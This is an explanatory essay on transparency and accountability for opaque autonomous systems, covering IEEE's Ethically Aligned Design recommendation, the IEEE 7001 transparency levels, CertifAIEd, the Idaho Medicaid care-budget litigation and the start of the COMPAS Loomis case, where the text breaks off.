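# Transparency and accountability for autonomous and intelligent systems whose logic cannot be inspected

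## What the IEEE recommendation says and what it assumes

Autonomous and intelligent systems (A/IS) are software and machines that make or shape decisions with some independence from people. Examples include a bank's credit model, a program that sets a disabled person's care budget, a car's driving software and a chatbot. When such a system goes wrong, an outside overseer, such as a regulator, court, auditor or accident investigator, has to work out what happened. The most direct method is inspection, which means examining the system's internal logic (its rules, its code or the numbers it has learned from data) rather than watching its behaviour. Often overseers cannot do this, and a system whose workings they cannot learn is opaque to them.

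Opacity hinders two things that people want from such systems, transparency and accountability. A system is transparent to a given audience when that audience can get honest, relevant and understandable information about it. Accountability means that an identifiable party must justify what the system does and bear the consequences when it fails. The two usually occur together, since a court can hardly judge a justification it cannot check, but either can exist without the other. A company may publish all its code while nobody answers for the results, and an insurer may pay for every injury that a secret program causes without anyone learning why it caused them.

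In December 2016, a committee working under the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) proposed a three-sentence rule for systems that overseers cannot inspect. IEEE is a professional body for engineers that had more than 420,000 members in over 160 countries, according to its *Executive Summary* (2017). The rule is in the Law chapter of *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), a draft to which over a hundred people contributed.

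### The three sentences

According to the first, the logic and rules in a system "must be available to overseers of systems, if possible". According to the second, when the logic "cannot be made available" to inspectors, there must be "alternative ways" of serving "the values of transparency". The third adds that such systems "should be subject to risk assessments and rigorous testing".

Inspection is therefore the default, and overseers are the people entitled to it. This requires less than publication, since a vendor could comply by showing its code to a regulator under a confidentiality agreement. The phrase "logic and rules" fits a handwritten program, in which a line of code might refuse any applicant below a certain income, better than it fits a machine-learning model. Such a model consists largely of parameters, which are numbers that a training procedure has adjusted until the outputs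 came out right. Someone could have all of them and still not know why the model refused a particular applicant. Handing over the parameters would comply with the wording of the first sentence but probably not serve its purpose.

The recommendation therefore depends heavily on what "if possible" means. Trade-secret law, a licence agreement and mathematical complexity can each prevent an overseer from inspecting a system's logic, but they make inspection impossible in very different senses, and the committee did not say which sense it meant.

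The second sentence makes a concession by requiring the alternatives to uphold only "the values of transparency". I take these values to be the purposes that seeing the logic would have served, such as catching errors, contesting a decision and finding who is to blame. Different purposes call for different substitutes. For example, published error rates help an agency choose between two products but do very little for a person whom the chosen product has wrongly turned down.

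The third sentence weakens "must" to "should" just as the measures become concrete. A risk assessment is a structured judgement of what harm a system could do, how likely and severe that harm is, and what would reduce it. It is unclear whether the committee meant assessment and testing to be the "alternative ways" or something required in addition to them. If a vendor tests its product thoroughly and files the results away, the product may well be safer, but overseers know no more about it than before. Testing upholds transparency only when someone outside sees what was tested and what the results were. Read literally, "such systems" also limits the testing to systems that overseers cannot inspect. Readable code needs testing too, because reading it will not reveal that the input data are wrong.

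### From a draft rule to a principle

The 2016 document was a draft for public discussion, open to comment until March 2017, and it labelled its proposals "candidate recommendations". In version 1, the three sentences appeared under a question about individual rights that used governments as the example. Version 2 kept them and placed them under governmental use of A/IS. IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* confirms that version 2 was released in December 2017.

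IEEE published the first edition proper of *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2019. Its executive summary omits the point about overseers that appeared in version 2's summary and lists eight general principles. The fifth holds that the basis of a particular decision "should always be discoverable". The 2016 rule concerned the logic of a whole system, whereas this principle concerns the basis of one decision. That makes it easier to satisfy in one respect, since a good record of inputs and steps might reveal the basis of a decision to someone who never sees the code. But the principle is also stricter, because "if possible" has become "always". Read literally, it excludes systems that the older rule would have allowed after enough testing. *Ethically Aligned Design* concedes in the chapter explaining the principle that some tasks "may defy simple explanation", but does not say what should happen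 in those cases.

The idea of a substitute for inspection returns in the 2019 Law chapter, in recommendations about systems for use in courts and policing. The IEEE committee advised policymakers that evidence of a system's effectiveness, or of its operators' competence, may sometimes offer "a more efficient means to informed trust" than disclosure does. It also said that policymakers should protect intellectual property where appropriate, but should not let it block the limited disclosure needed to check effectiveness, fairness and safety. For example, the committee suggested a "public interest steward", a trusted third party who would see the sensitive material, answer the question at issue and keep the details confidential. For commercial secrets this is better than the 2016 fallback, because someone outside the company would see the material.

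None of these texts is binding, so a vendor that ignores the recommendation breaks no rule. IEEE's *Methodologies to Guide Ethical Research and Design*, a chapter of version 2, carries a disclaimer that the recommendations in version 2 are expert advice from committee members and that IEEE itself takes no position on them. The first edition opens with a similar notice, so the "must" of 2016 is also expert advice. IEEE's technical standards use "shall" for requirements, and the house style discourages "must" for that purpose. The recommendation gains force only if a legislature, a buyer drafting a contract or a standards group takes it up, as the group behind the transparency standard IEEE 7001 did with the related call for testable levels of transparency.

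### How much room the fallback has in government

The rule about overseers is the second of four in its section of the 2016 draft, and the first severely limits it. The IEEE committee wrote that governments should not use systems that cannot give an account of the law and facts essential to a decision or risk score. For example, they should not use "statistical analysis alone" to establish that a citizen committed fraud. The ability to explain its reasoning "must be required" of the system. A court should be able to review every decision of a public authority, and the parties, their lawyers and the court must have access to all the data and information the system generated and used.

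The remaining two rules concern appeals and records. People should have a forum where they can present extenuating circumstances to a human being, and an agency should not automate a policy that has never gone through any rulemaking procedure. Systems should also generate audit trails, which let a reader reconstruct a decision. These trails should name the individuals who recorded the facts and set out "the rules applied in every mini-decision made by the system". Version 2 added that third parties should be able to check the trails, and that evaluation of the systems should be statistically sound, which is the closest the recommendation comes to defining "rigorous".

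Even if a government may not use a system that cannot explain itself, overseers may still need testing as a substitute for inspection, because a system can explain its outputs without letting anyone inspect its workings. An explanation is an account of why a system produced a particular output, and it may not match what happened inside. Suppose that a welfare agency buys a program whose vendor keeps the code secret, and that the program prints, with each decision, the regulation it applied and the facts it relied on. The program meets the requirement to explain itself, but overseers still cannot inspect it, so the fallback of testing applies. Without testing, no outsider could tell whether the printed reasons were the real ones. Fewer systems would need this fallback if the courts' right to "all data and information" extended to the code.

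A learned model that gives each claimant a fraud score is much less able to meet the first rule, because it applies no rule of law and may have no statable reason for the score. The committee seems to have known how much this excluded. In the same chapter it recommended that systems always be able to show the process that led to their actions, and prefaced this with "although we acknowledge this cannot be done currently". So by the committee's own view of the technology, the first rule barred much of machine learning from decisions about individual citizens. A developer might attach a second program that generates reasons for the score, but whether those reasons are "essential" to it would be in dispute.

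The first rule does not cover some public uses, such as forecasting how many hospital beds a region will need in winter, because they do not decide any individual's case. Apart from these, the fallback in government mostly applies to systems that are closed because someone is keeping their workings secret. This is awkward because secrecy is the one obstacle an agency can remove itself, by refusing to buy a system without the right to inspect it.

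The first rule does not apply outside government, and the fallback has far more scope there. Although the fallback appears under a heading about the state, its wording covers AI systems in general, so a private lender or a car maker could follow it as written.

### A warning from the methods chapter

The IEEE methods chapter of 2017 states that software developers regularly build with "black-box" components that they often do not fully understand, and that deep learning is a growing source of them. It doubts that developers will, for the foreseeable future, be able to guarantee that a system behaves as intended in every circumstance. It still holds the humans who design, build, test and use the system responsible for its errors and harms.

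The IEEE recommendation advised using opaque components "only with extraordinary caution and ethical care" and, where a process remains somewhat opaque, seeking "indirect means of validating results and detecting harms". It compared a traceable record of a system's computations to an aircraft's flight recorder, and acknowledged that some descriptions of a system's behaviour might have to be put together after the event. The chapter also recommended that engineers document data flows, performance, limitations and risks, which provides a starting point for indirect validation.

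This advice is hard to reconcile with the Law chapter, which offers rigorous testing as compensation for a closed system. The methods committee advised caution because the results of such components "cannot be fully inspected, validated, or justified by ordinary means", and testing is the most ordinary means of validation. The two positions are compatible only if the testing is better than usual, or if everyone accepts that it will miss some errors.

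### Three sources of opacity

How well testing can substitute for inspection depends on why the system cannot be inspected. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), separated three sources of opacity. A company or a state may keep a system secret, the people who need to understand it may lack the technical skill to read it, or the system may work in a way and at a scale that human reasoning cannot follow even with full access and skill. The first edition of IEEE's text covers all three in a passage about operators: a machine-learning system might leave no clear record of its steps, and where records exist, operators might lack access to them or the expertise to decipher them.

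A small example shows how the three differ, and what an overseer can learn by different routes. Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a formula, with income and debt in thousands:

score = 50 + 2 × income − 3 × debt + 10 × years at current address

The bank lends to applicants who score 100 points or more. An applicant with an income of 30,000, debts of 12,000 and one year at her address scores 50 + 60 − 36 + 10 = 84, so the bank refuses her.

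An overseer with black-box access can submit applications and see the results, but cannot see the formula. She can resubmit the same application with three years at the address instead of one. The score comes back as 104 and the bank would lend, so she learns that moving house recently was enough to get this applicant refused. If the bank reports scores and she knows the general form of the formula, she can work out all four of its numbers from four well-chosen applications. She needs many more if the bank reports only yes or no.

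White-box access lets her examine the formula and run it. She can see that each year at an address is worth as much as 5,000 of income, but not why. For that she needs outside-the-box information, meaning documents and data about how the bank built and tested the system. These might show that the bank derived the formula from past loans to homeowners and never checked it on tenants, who move more often. She could not have learned this from the formula or from any number of trial applications.

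If a vendor withholds the formula by calling it a trade secret, the remedy is legal. An overseer can get access through a court order, a contract term or a confidential reviewer, and the formula then takes a minute to read. The IEEE methods committee pointed out that biomedical, civil and aerospace engineering routinely reconcile proprietary technology with public oversight. An overseer who accepts testing instead of inspection in this case gives up access it could have had.

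Lack of skill needs a different remedy. If the bank sends the applicant's lawyer ten thousand lines of code with the formula buried in them, she has disclosure but understands no more than before, and more disclosure would make matters worse. She needs an expert, or a plain-language account that an expert has checked. In the longer run, courts and agencies need staff who can read such material.

Opacity is hardest to remedy when it comes from the model's complexity. If the bank replaces its formula with a neural network of a million parameters and gives the lawyer's expert full access, the expert can follow all the arithmetic for this applicant and reproduce the refusal exactly, but still not find a reason the applicant could dispute. Burrell attributed this to a mismatch between how such models optimise over very many variables at once and how people reason. A court order or a training course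 doesn't remove that mismatch. The bank can return to a simpler model, or it can keep the network and rely on tests, software that approximately explains its decisions, and limits on what it may decide. White-box access is still useful because it lets the expert search systematically for small changes that flip a decision, and confirm that the model under test is the one the bank uses.

This is the case for which the IEEE fallback makes most sense, but its wording covers all three cases. "Cannot be made available" can describe a network that nobody can interpret or one that a company is unwilling to disclose. The methods committee wrote of intellectual property that "cannot be released to the general public", where "cannot" clearly means that the owner has a right to refuse. The sources often overlap, and a vendor with a complicated model has good reason to cite both secrecy and complexity.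 It makes sense to address secrecy first, because until a competent person has inspected the model, the only evidence of its complexity is the vendor's word.

### What the text leaves open

The recommendation does not specify who decides whether inspection is possible. The vendor is a poor judge because, although it knows the system best, it also gains most from a finding that inspection is impossible. In the sentence just before the rule, transparency and accountability are "primary objectives" for designers, so one could fairly ask whether inspection is possible while the designer is still choosing a method. At that stage the bank can still pick the formula over the network. If the question is asked only after the network is running, the designer's choice has already made inspection impossible, and that impossibility then excuses the choice.

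"Overseers" is equally loose. It covers both the official who bought a system and an ombudsman who first hears of it through a complaint, but the official has a stake in the purchase looking wise. The methods committee saw the lack of independent review as a problem in itself and wanted an internationally coordinated body to provide it. In 2019 the IEEE principles replaced the word with a list of audiences (users, creators and certifiers, accident investigators, people in legal proceedings, the public) and accepted that each needs a different level of transparency. For users, a household robot might have a button that makes it explain its last action. A certifier would want to see the algorithms and evidence that someone had verified them. The same edition recommended registers that would let anyone find out who is legally responsible for a system, which would help with accountability without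 requiring anyone to inspect the system.

The recommendation does not specify how many tests count as "rigorous". If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, and the tests resemble real use, then with 95 per cent confidence its true failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Three thousand clean tests therefore support a claim of fewer than one failure in a thousand, and a claim of fewer than one in ten thousand takes about thirty thousand. This also assumes that testers recognise a failure when they see one. The bank's testers often will not, because nobody finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

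An average can also hide a high failure rate in a small group. If one applicant in fifty has recently arrived in the country, a sample of three thousand contains about sixty recent arrivals. Even if the sample shows no failures among those sixty, the failure rate for recent arrivals could still be nearly one in twenty.

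## IEEE 7001: transparency as a set of testable levels

The 2016 recommendation gave overseers no scale for judging how transparent a system was. On 7 December 2016, the same month the draft came out, IEEE approved a project, P7001, to write one. According to IEEE's record, its board approved the standard in December 2021, and IEEE published it in March 2022 as IEEE 7001-2021.

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at UWE Bristol, chaired the working group. In Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), he made what he called a radical proposition, that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. The published standard keeps this as its general principle. It covers robots, vehicles, and software such as chatbots and medical recommender systems. It also covers machine learning and the data developers use to train a system. The standard defines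 levels of transparency and what a developer must demonstrate to claim each one, but it gives no advice on how to make systems or their training data transparent.

### One definition and five audiences

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard in detail but abbreviates the levels and words them for robots, so the published text may differ in places. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented in a form and at a level of detail meaningful to the recipient.

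Because the information can come from the designers, a document may count as transparency even if the machine itself provides none. The draft treats explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can use.

IEEE 7001 sets a separate transparency scale for each of five audiences: users, the general public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Level 1 requires something a well-designed product already has or could easily add. Higher levels go beyond normal practice, and some depend on techniques that were still research topics in 2021. An assessor decides only whether the required property is demonstrably present.

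For users, level 1 requires a manual explaining how the robot will behave in different circumstances, and level 2 requires the manual to be an interactive simulation. At level 3 the robot can answer the question "why did you just do that?", and at level 4 it can answer "what would you do if...?" The draft leaves level 5 undefined. For the public, level 1 requires a machine to identify itself as a machine, and later levels add warnings and information about the data the machine collects.

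### From documents to source code

Safety certifiers need evidence of verification, which checks that the maker built the system correctly, and of validation, which checks that it is the right system for the job. The lowest level requires only a technical specification and an account of how the maker verified and validated the system. In Winfield and colleagues' worked examples, descriptions of the system and its validation meet level 2, and a high-level model, such as a simulation, meets level 3.

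Only the higher levels require source code and everything a certifier needs to repeat the maker's tests, such as metrics and benchmarks. For a system that learns, this includes details of the training data's contents and sources. Winfield and colleagues do not number these levels, but they are presumably 4 and 5.

At the lower levels, a certifier reads about tests that someone else ran. She can judge whether the tests were sensible, but has to trust the maker about the results. In 2017 Winfield wanted certifiers to have "verified test results", and the higher levels let them verify the results themselves. This is useful even for a neural network that nobody can interpret, because a certifier who has the network and the test data can rerun the tests and check whether the error rate matches the one the maker reported.

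### A flight recorder for robots

The scale for accident investigators is modelled on aviation, where a flight data recorder logs what happened before a crash. In 2017 Winfield argued that it should be illegal to operate an autonomous system without a similar device. He and Marina Jirotka of the University of Oxford have been developing an "ethical black box", which, according to UWE Bristol's *Responsible robots*, logs a robot's behaviour in the same way.

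Suppose a cleaning robot runs into a patient in a hospital corridor. The table gives the draft's requirement at each level and illustrates what an investigator might learn from it. The levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets the requirements of levels 1 to 3.

| Level | What the draft requires | What an investigator might learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Only what witnesses saw |
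| 1 | A device that records the surroundings before and during an accident | The patient stepped out of a doorway and the robot did not slow down |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to the motors | A sensor registered an obstacle two seconds before the collision |
| 3 | A log in an open or industry-standard format that includes high-level decisions | The robot chose to continue instead of stopping |
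| 4 | A log that includes the reasons for those decisions | The robot had classified the patient as a curtain |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log | How all these events fit together on a timeline |

Levels 1 and 2 need only ordinary engineering. Level 3 was harder in 2021 because robots in general had no standard log format. Level 4 requires access to processes inside the control system that a robot's programming interface would not normally expose, so designers have to build in that access from the start. The difference between levels 2 and 4 matters in practice. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* criticizes the simple recorders in driverless cars for showing investigators what went wrong but not why.

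### A hospital cleaner and a teddy bear

A developer can use the levels to specify how transparent a system should be before building it, or to assess how transparent it is afterwards. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the specification with nextVac, a fictional maker of household vacuum cleaners that wants to sell a cleaning robot to hospitals, clinics and care homes. Its staff visit such places and talk to healthcare workers, facilities managers and cleaning contractors. They then choose a level for each audience and write down their reasons. Next they draft a product design and assess its ethical risks under BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots. They repeat the process until the design is feasible, suits the customers and deals with the risks.

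The nextVac specification gives users a manual and an interactive online guide, which is level 2. It excludes levels 3 and 4 because the robot has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds will indicate. The public also gets level 2, with visible cues showing where the sensors are and published information about what data the robot stores. At level 3, certifiers get a simulation and investigators get a log that includes high-level decisions but no personal data.

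The levels for lawyers mostly concern the company. nextVac already has a certified quality-management system (level 1). It will carry out the ethical risk assessment (level 2), it has procedures for ethical governance (level 3), and it keeps complete audit trails for all of these (level 4).

Winfield and colleagues do not describe an assessment of the robot, but one could go as follows. Suppose nextVac builds everything as planned, except that the log uses the company's own file format. An assessor tries the online guide and the simulation, reads the audit trails and finds that they match the specification. The log contains the robot's decisions, but level 3 also requires a standard format, and a system must meet a level's requirements in full. The robot therefore drops to level 2 for investigators, and nextVac must either change the format or justify the lower level.

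Winfield and colleagues assess RoboTED, a fictional internet-connected teddy bear. Its eyes are cameras that recognise faces, and it talks to children through a cloud-based chatbot.

| Audience | Cleaner as specified | Cleaner as built, in the supposed case | RoboTED as assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| General public | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Safety certifiers | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Accident investigators | 3 | 2 | 2 |
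| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The bear's level 2 rating for investigators assumes that its makers added a data recorder after a risk assessment recommended one. The original design had no event log, so most accidents would have been impossible to investigate.

### What an unreadable system can score

Suppose that nextVac replaces the cleaner's control program with a neural network that nobody can interpret. The company can still meet every level in its specification. It can write the manual from test results and run the network in a simulated hospital. It can log decisions such as "stop" or "continue" if the network outputs such decisions. The levels for lawyers depend on how the company is run, so the new technology hardly affects them. For certifiers, the cleaner might even exceed level 3, since nextVac can hand over the code, the network and the training data whether or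 not anyone understands them.

The scores would be the same but less adequate. One of nextVac's reasons for stopping at level 3 for investigators was that the robot does not learn, which would no longer be true.

Opacity can prevent a system from meeting the levels that require reasons, which are levels 3 and 4 for users and level 4 for investigators. It can also prevent the system from meeting level 5 for investigators, which builds on level 4, even though a tool for displaying the log would be simple to write. A designer can meet part of level 4 by dividing up the controller. If one network labels objects and a readable rule then decides whether to stop, the log can show that the robot continued because the label was "curtain", but not why the network mistook a patient for a curtain.

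A language model can easily give users a fluent reply to "why did you just do that?", but the definition also requires the reply to be honest. In *AI Watch*, a review of IEEE documents for the European Commission, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) warned that some explanation methods may not reflect how a system actually reached its decision, and that different runs of the same method can explain the same case differently. An assessor who checks only that the robot has a "why" function would miss these problems.

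A high score shows that certain people can get certain information about a system, not that the system is safe. RoboTED reached level 2 for certifiers partly because it met a safety standard for electric toys. But the hazards in its risk assessment included a child becoming addicted to the bear or believing that it cares for her, and meeting an electric toy standard is weak evidence about either. The bear's log is also limited, because at level 2 it does not have to record decisions or the reasons for them.

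The threshold for compliance is also very low. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, so an opaque machine with a proper user manual would qualify. Winfield and colleagues consider it misleading to say just that a system "is compliant", and want developers to report the level for every audience. They think the right levels depend on how much harm the system could do, and that an ethical risk assessment should guide the choice. The specification is therefore only as good as the risk assessment, which Winfield, in *RoboTed a case study in ethical risk assessment*, calls a subjective process that may not expose every risk.

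Even so, the levels improve on the "if possible" of 2016 in one way, because a system that cannot give its reasons gets a lower number on a scale others can read. Winfield and colleagues argue that assessment is especially valuable for machine-learning systems when it exposes gaps like this. But the standard sets no minimum level for any kind of product, so a buyer or regulator has to set one.

### How testable the levels are

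The working group had trouble deciding what should count as transparent. A raw log may be too obscure to help anyone, while an explanation adds the system's own interpretation, which may be wrong. The group also found it hard to define compliance for some audiences because it couldn't easily foresee what they would want the information for. Winfield and colleagues add that explanations can make people over-confident in a system, and that transparency can conflict with security and privacy. For instance, an explanation from RoboTED might reveal personal details about the child who owns it.

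Soler Garrido and colleagues compared the October 2021 draft of P7001 with the European Union's proposed AI Act. Two experts reviewed each of eight IEEE documents and gave scores of up to 1 for how broadly and deeply it covered the Act's requirements. P7001 scored 0.75 on record-keeping, the highest score any document received on any requirement. It scored 0.38 on human oversight and 0.22 on information for users. The reviewers described the scores as only indicative.

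They also doubted whether assessors could apply some of the levels consistently, because the draft relied on words such as "detailed", "appropriate" and "accessible". They were least sure about the highest levels, including those that require explanations in natural language. Compliance is therefore hardest to test for explanations, which opaque systems also have the most difficulty providing, and easiest to test for the recorder, because an assessor can open a log and see whether it contains time-stamped sensor readings.

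Published assessments of real products under IEEE 7001 are hard to find. *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, by McGinn, Scott, Winfield and colleagues, studied a robot much like nextVac's but used the risk-assessment method of BS 8611. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of robots meant to support people's wellbeing, still described auditing approaches for robots as limited. With so few public examples, nobody can yet say whether two independent assessors would give the same system the same levels.

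The 2021 edition of the standard was still current in August 2026. Winfield and colleagues had hoped for versions specific to fields such as healthcare and vehicles, but IEEE lists no active projects for the working group. Elsewhere, ISO/IEC (2025) published a taxonomy of transparency information that includes access to a system's internal elements, and a 2026 list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité shows European standards on logging and transparency still under development.

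### CertifAIEd and opaque components

IEEE also runs a certification programme, CertifAIEd, whose transparency criteria are separate from IEEE 7001. IEEE states that the document containing them is not an IEEE standard. An assessor first judges how much harm a system could do, which determines how many requirements apply. The assessor then scores the evidence from 1 to 5, and a 3 is usually enough to pass. The criteria cover six factors that promote transparency, such as clear descriptions of how a system operates, and three that obstruct it: hidden side effects, fear of liability and the protection of trade secrets.

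The published criteria, the most general of three tiers, rely on an opaque component's behaviour and do not require anyone to read a system's logic. The developer must design the system to behave predictably in different environments, log the outcome for every input and send the logs periodically to a central server for audit. The system must also detect and correct departures from its expected behaviour. Simulation before the design work is only recommended, although it may be the best chance of finding a fault in an unreadable component before anyone gets hurt. Complete logging also reduces privacy, because "every input" to a care robot or a chatbot could include everything a person says to it.

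The criteria are stricter about secrecy and do not let organisations use trade secrets as a reason to minimise or avoid transparency. This separates two obstacles that the 2016 phrase "cannot be made available" combined. But the evidence they require is weaker than the rule. A company has to document its transparency practice and explain its "choices and compromises", which could satisfy an assessor without any outsider seeing the code. Another item of evidence is an absence of court cases about the product's transparency, which might only mean that nobody outside the company knew enough to sue.

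Soler Garrido and colleagues reviewed the 2019 version of the criteria and found that they neglected or barely covered the explainability of AI models. Many requirements used words such as "adequate" or "right mechanism", with little guidance on how to turn evidence into a score, so the result could depend largely on the individual assessor. They noted that IEEE had since developed a fuller assessment process that might address this.

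## Secret formulas in two American courts: Idaho care budgets and COMPAS

Under IEEE's certification criteria, trade secrets do not excuse a lack of transparency, but the criteria bind only companies that want the certificate. In the United States, a person who wants to see a secret formula whose owner has not sought certification may have to persuade a judge. In 2016, a federal court in Idaho ruled against a formula that set disabled people's care budgets. The same year, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges keep using a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, although the company kept the score's weights secret. Both formulas were probably simple enough for a competent person to read, so the main obstacle was their owners' refusal to show them.

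### A care budget from a spreadsheet

Medicaid, the public health insurance that American states run with federal support, pays for some disabled people to live at home instead of in an institution. Idaho's programme for adults with developmental disabilities had about 3,600 participants, each with an annual budget for care. In July 2011 the state's Department of Health and Welfare sent notices cutting some of these budgets. Courthouse News quoted the participants' complaint that the cuts were as high as 42 per cent and came without explanation.

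Richard Eppink, legal director of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho, asked the department how it had arrived at the figures. It replied that this was a trade secret, according to an interview with Eppink reported in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (Stanley, 2017). The department later offered to show the information to twelve participants if they signed a confidentiality agreement, but they refused, the Associated Press (2016) reported. Such an agreement would have left thousands of other people unable to check their budgets. The case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, began in January 2012, and by Eppink's account the judge ordered the department to disclose the formula within a couple of weeks.

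The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) shows that the state's secret formula for care budgets was a list of additions and subtractions. An assessor interviewed the participant and a relative or guardian, then recorded how much help the person needed with tasks such as eating and using the toilet. The software started from a fixed sum, the "constant", and adjusted it for each answer. For a plaintiff known as K.C., the constant in 2011–12 was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which made $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

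Anyone with the list of amounts could repeat this sum, but the formula was kept secret from the participants. The officials who relied on it did not understand it either. When Eppink questioned the department's staff under oath, each said that somebody else understood how the assessment became a dollar figure.

### What the experts found

The plaintiffs' lawyers hired experts to examine the formula and the data behind it, which Eppink said cost about $50,000. The department had started with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had a Medicaid number that matched nothing in the department's systems, and others had gaps or absurd values, such as a budget of $24 million for one person. The department loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733.

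The formula therefore rested on about a fifth of the original records. The US District Court for the District of Idaho wrote that 66 per cent went unused, which is correct only if the count starts after the first 1,300 were removed. The department argued that the remaining sample was still statistically significant, but the court reasoned that so many known errors pointed to unknown ones and to poor quality control. The missing records were also not a random selection. The department's own analyst found one region substantially underrepresented, which he blamed on a change in its record-keeping.

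Eppink said the experts also found fundamental statistical flaws in the formula's structure. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to correct its deficiencies, and the court did not resolve the dispute. The court had other evidence that the formula set some budgets too low. One official estimated that about 15 per cent of participants might need more than their calculated budget, and another said up to 10 per cent, so several hundred people were probably getting too little. Staff had also raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered, before the department abolished that procedure. The 62 per cent figure can't be applied to all budgets, since people with inadequate budgets presumably had the most reason to ask for reconsideration.

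The department answered with averages showing that the typical participant spent less than the budget allowed. Judge B. Lynn Winmill replied that "averages do not negate specifics". The department had never checked how many people received too little, and it had not recalculated the formula each year as it knew it should. A programme manager testified that the department had meant to test the formula regularly but stopped during the lawsuit on legal advice. The dispute over secrecy therefore delayed the testing that IEEE recommended for closed systems.

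Most of the damaging evidence, including the fact that the budget amounts came from only 733 records, would not have appeared in the formula or in trial runs of the software.

### What due process required

The US Constitution forbids states from taking a person's property without due process, or fair procedure. A federal appeals court had already held in this case that participants have a property interest in their benefits. To decide what procedures the state owed them, Winmill weighed the participants' stake, the risk of a mistaken cut, the value of extra safeguards, and the state's interest, including cost. He concluded that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, which violated due process.

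Winmill ordered the department to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to improve the formula and test it regularly. In a partial settlement, the parties agreed that participants and the public could inspect and copy the department's budget methods and tools. Idaho therefore had to provide both inspection and testing, whereas under IEEE's rule, testing is the alternative when inspection is unavailable. Publishing a formula does little for someone who cannot read the accompanying notice. The department also had to find each participant a competent helper before confirming a cut, because few of them could appeal alone.

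The one document still in dispute was the copyrighted assessment booklet that produced the scores used in the formula. A difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at their booklet, but they could not copy the questions or answers or use it at an appeal hearing. The publisher warned of lost sales and of people rehearsing their answers. Winmill held that the risk of error outweighed the harm the publisher described. He suggested releasing only the relevant scoring pages and worksheets, under a protective order restricting what recipients could do with them. This is very close to the "duly limited disclosure" that IEEE recommended three years later.

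### The replacement tool and its manual

The parties settled the rest of the case, and the court approved the agreement in January 2017. The department promised a new budget tool, aiming for 2019, and the court later set a deadline of June 2022. The department chose an assessment called the Supports Intensity Scale, which 20 states and the District of Columbia were using, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Medicaid Program* (2023). An assessor goes through 49 items with the participant and rates the type, frequency and daily duration of the support needed, each from 0 to 4.

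The department planned to give participants every rating and the scoring key, but withhold the manual that tells assessors what to consider when choosing a rating. It argued that the notice explained enough. The US District Court for the District of Idaho rejected this argument in its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023). Magistrate Judge Candy Dale wrote that without the manual, the assessment "remains a black box for participants". They could see that an assessor had given them a 2, for instance, but could not show that the manual called for a 3.

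Shortly before the ruling, the department had also proposed a second assessment by a different assessor. Dale doubted this would do more than postpone the problem. Two assessors who apply the same questionable instruction will agree with each other. She preferred giving participants conditional access to the manual. Failing that, the parties could agree on independent assessors who had the manual, helped participants with their challenges and testified for them. This would resemble IEEE's "public interest steward", except that the assessors would help the participants instead of reporting neutrally.

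The publisher, a professional association, refused to let participants see the manual under any circumstances, although it offered it for sale on its public website to buyers with certain qualifications. It had already given notice that it would not renew its contract. The ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) records that the court upheld Dale's ruling in March 2024. By then, the department had lost its new tool.

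The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) held the department in contempt for failing to put a new tool in place. Winmill faulted it for deciding on its own to delay the launch in 2022, when federal funding rules would have required it to run the old and new assessments side by side. He did not blame it for choosing a tool with a confidential manual. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had reviewed the options, and nobody seems to have foreseen the problem. Even so, one question to the publisher before the purchase would have exposed it, when the department could still have picked another tool.

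The department has had to go "back to square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). A special master, appointed by the court to move the settlement along, has been working with both sides since late 2024. In the meantime, the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* promises participants the highest budget they have received since July 2011. Disclosure exposed the formula's flaws and stopped the cuts, but nearly fifteen years after the notices the department still had no good replacement.

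### A risk score with five warnings

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial tool that Northpointe, now called Equivant, designed for prison and probation services. It uses a person's criminal file and an interview to score their risk of pretrial misconduct, reoffending and violent reoffending, each from one to ten. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the general form of the violence score, a weighted sum of factors such as age, age at first arrest and history of violence, but omits the weights.

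*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, a Wisconsin Supreme Court decision, describes the facts of the dispute. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison. The trial judge nevertheless told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison.

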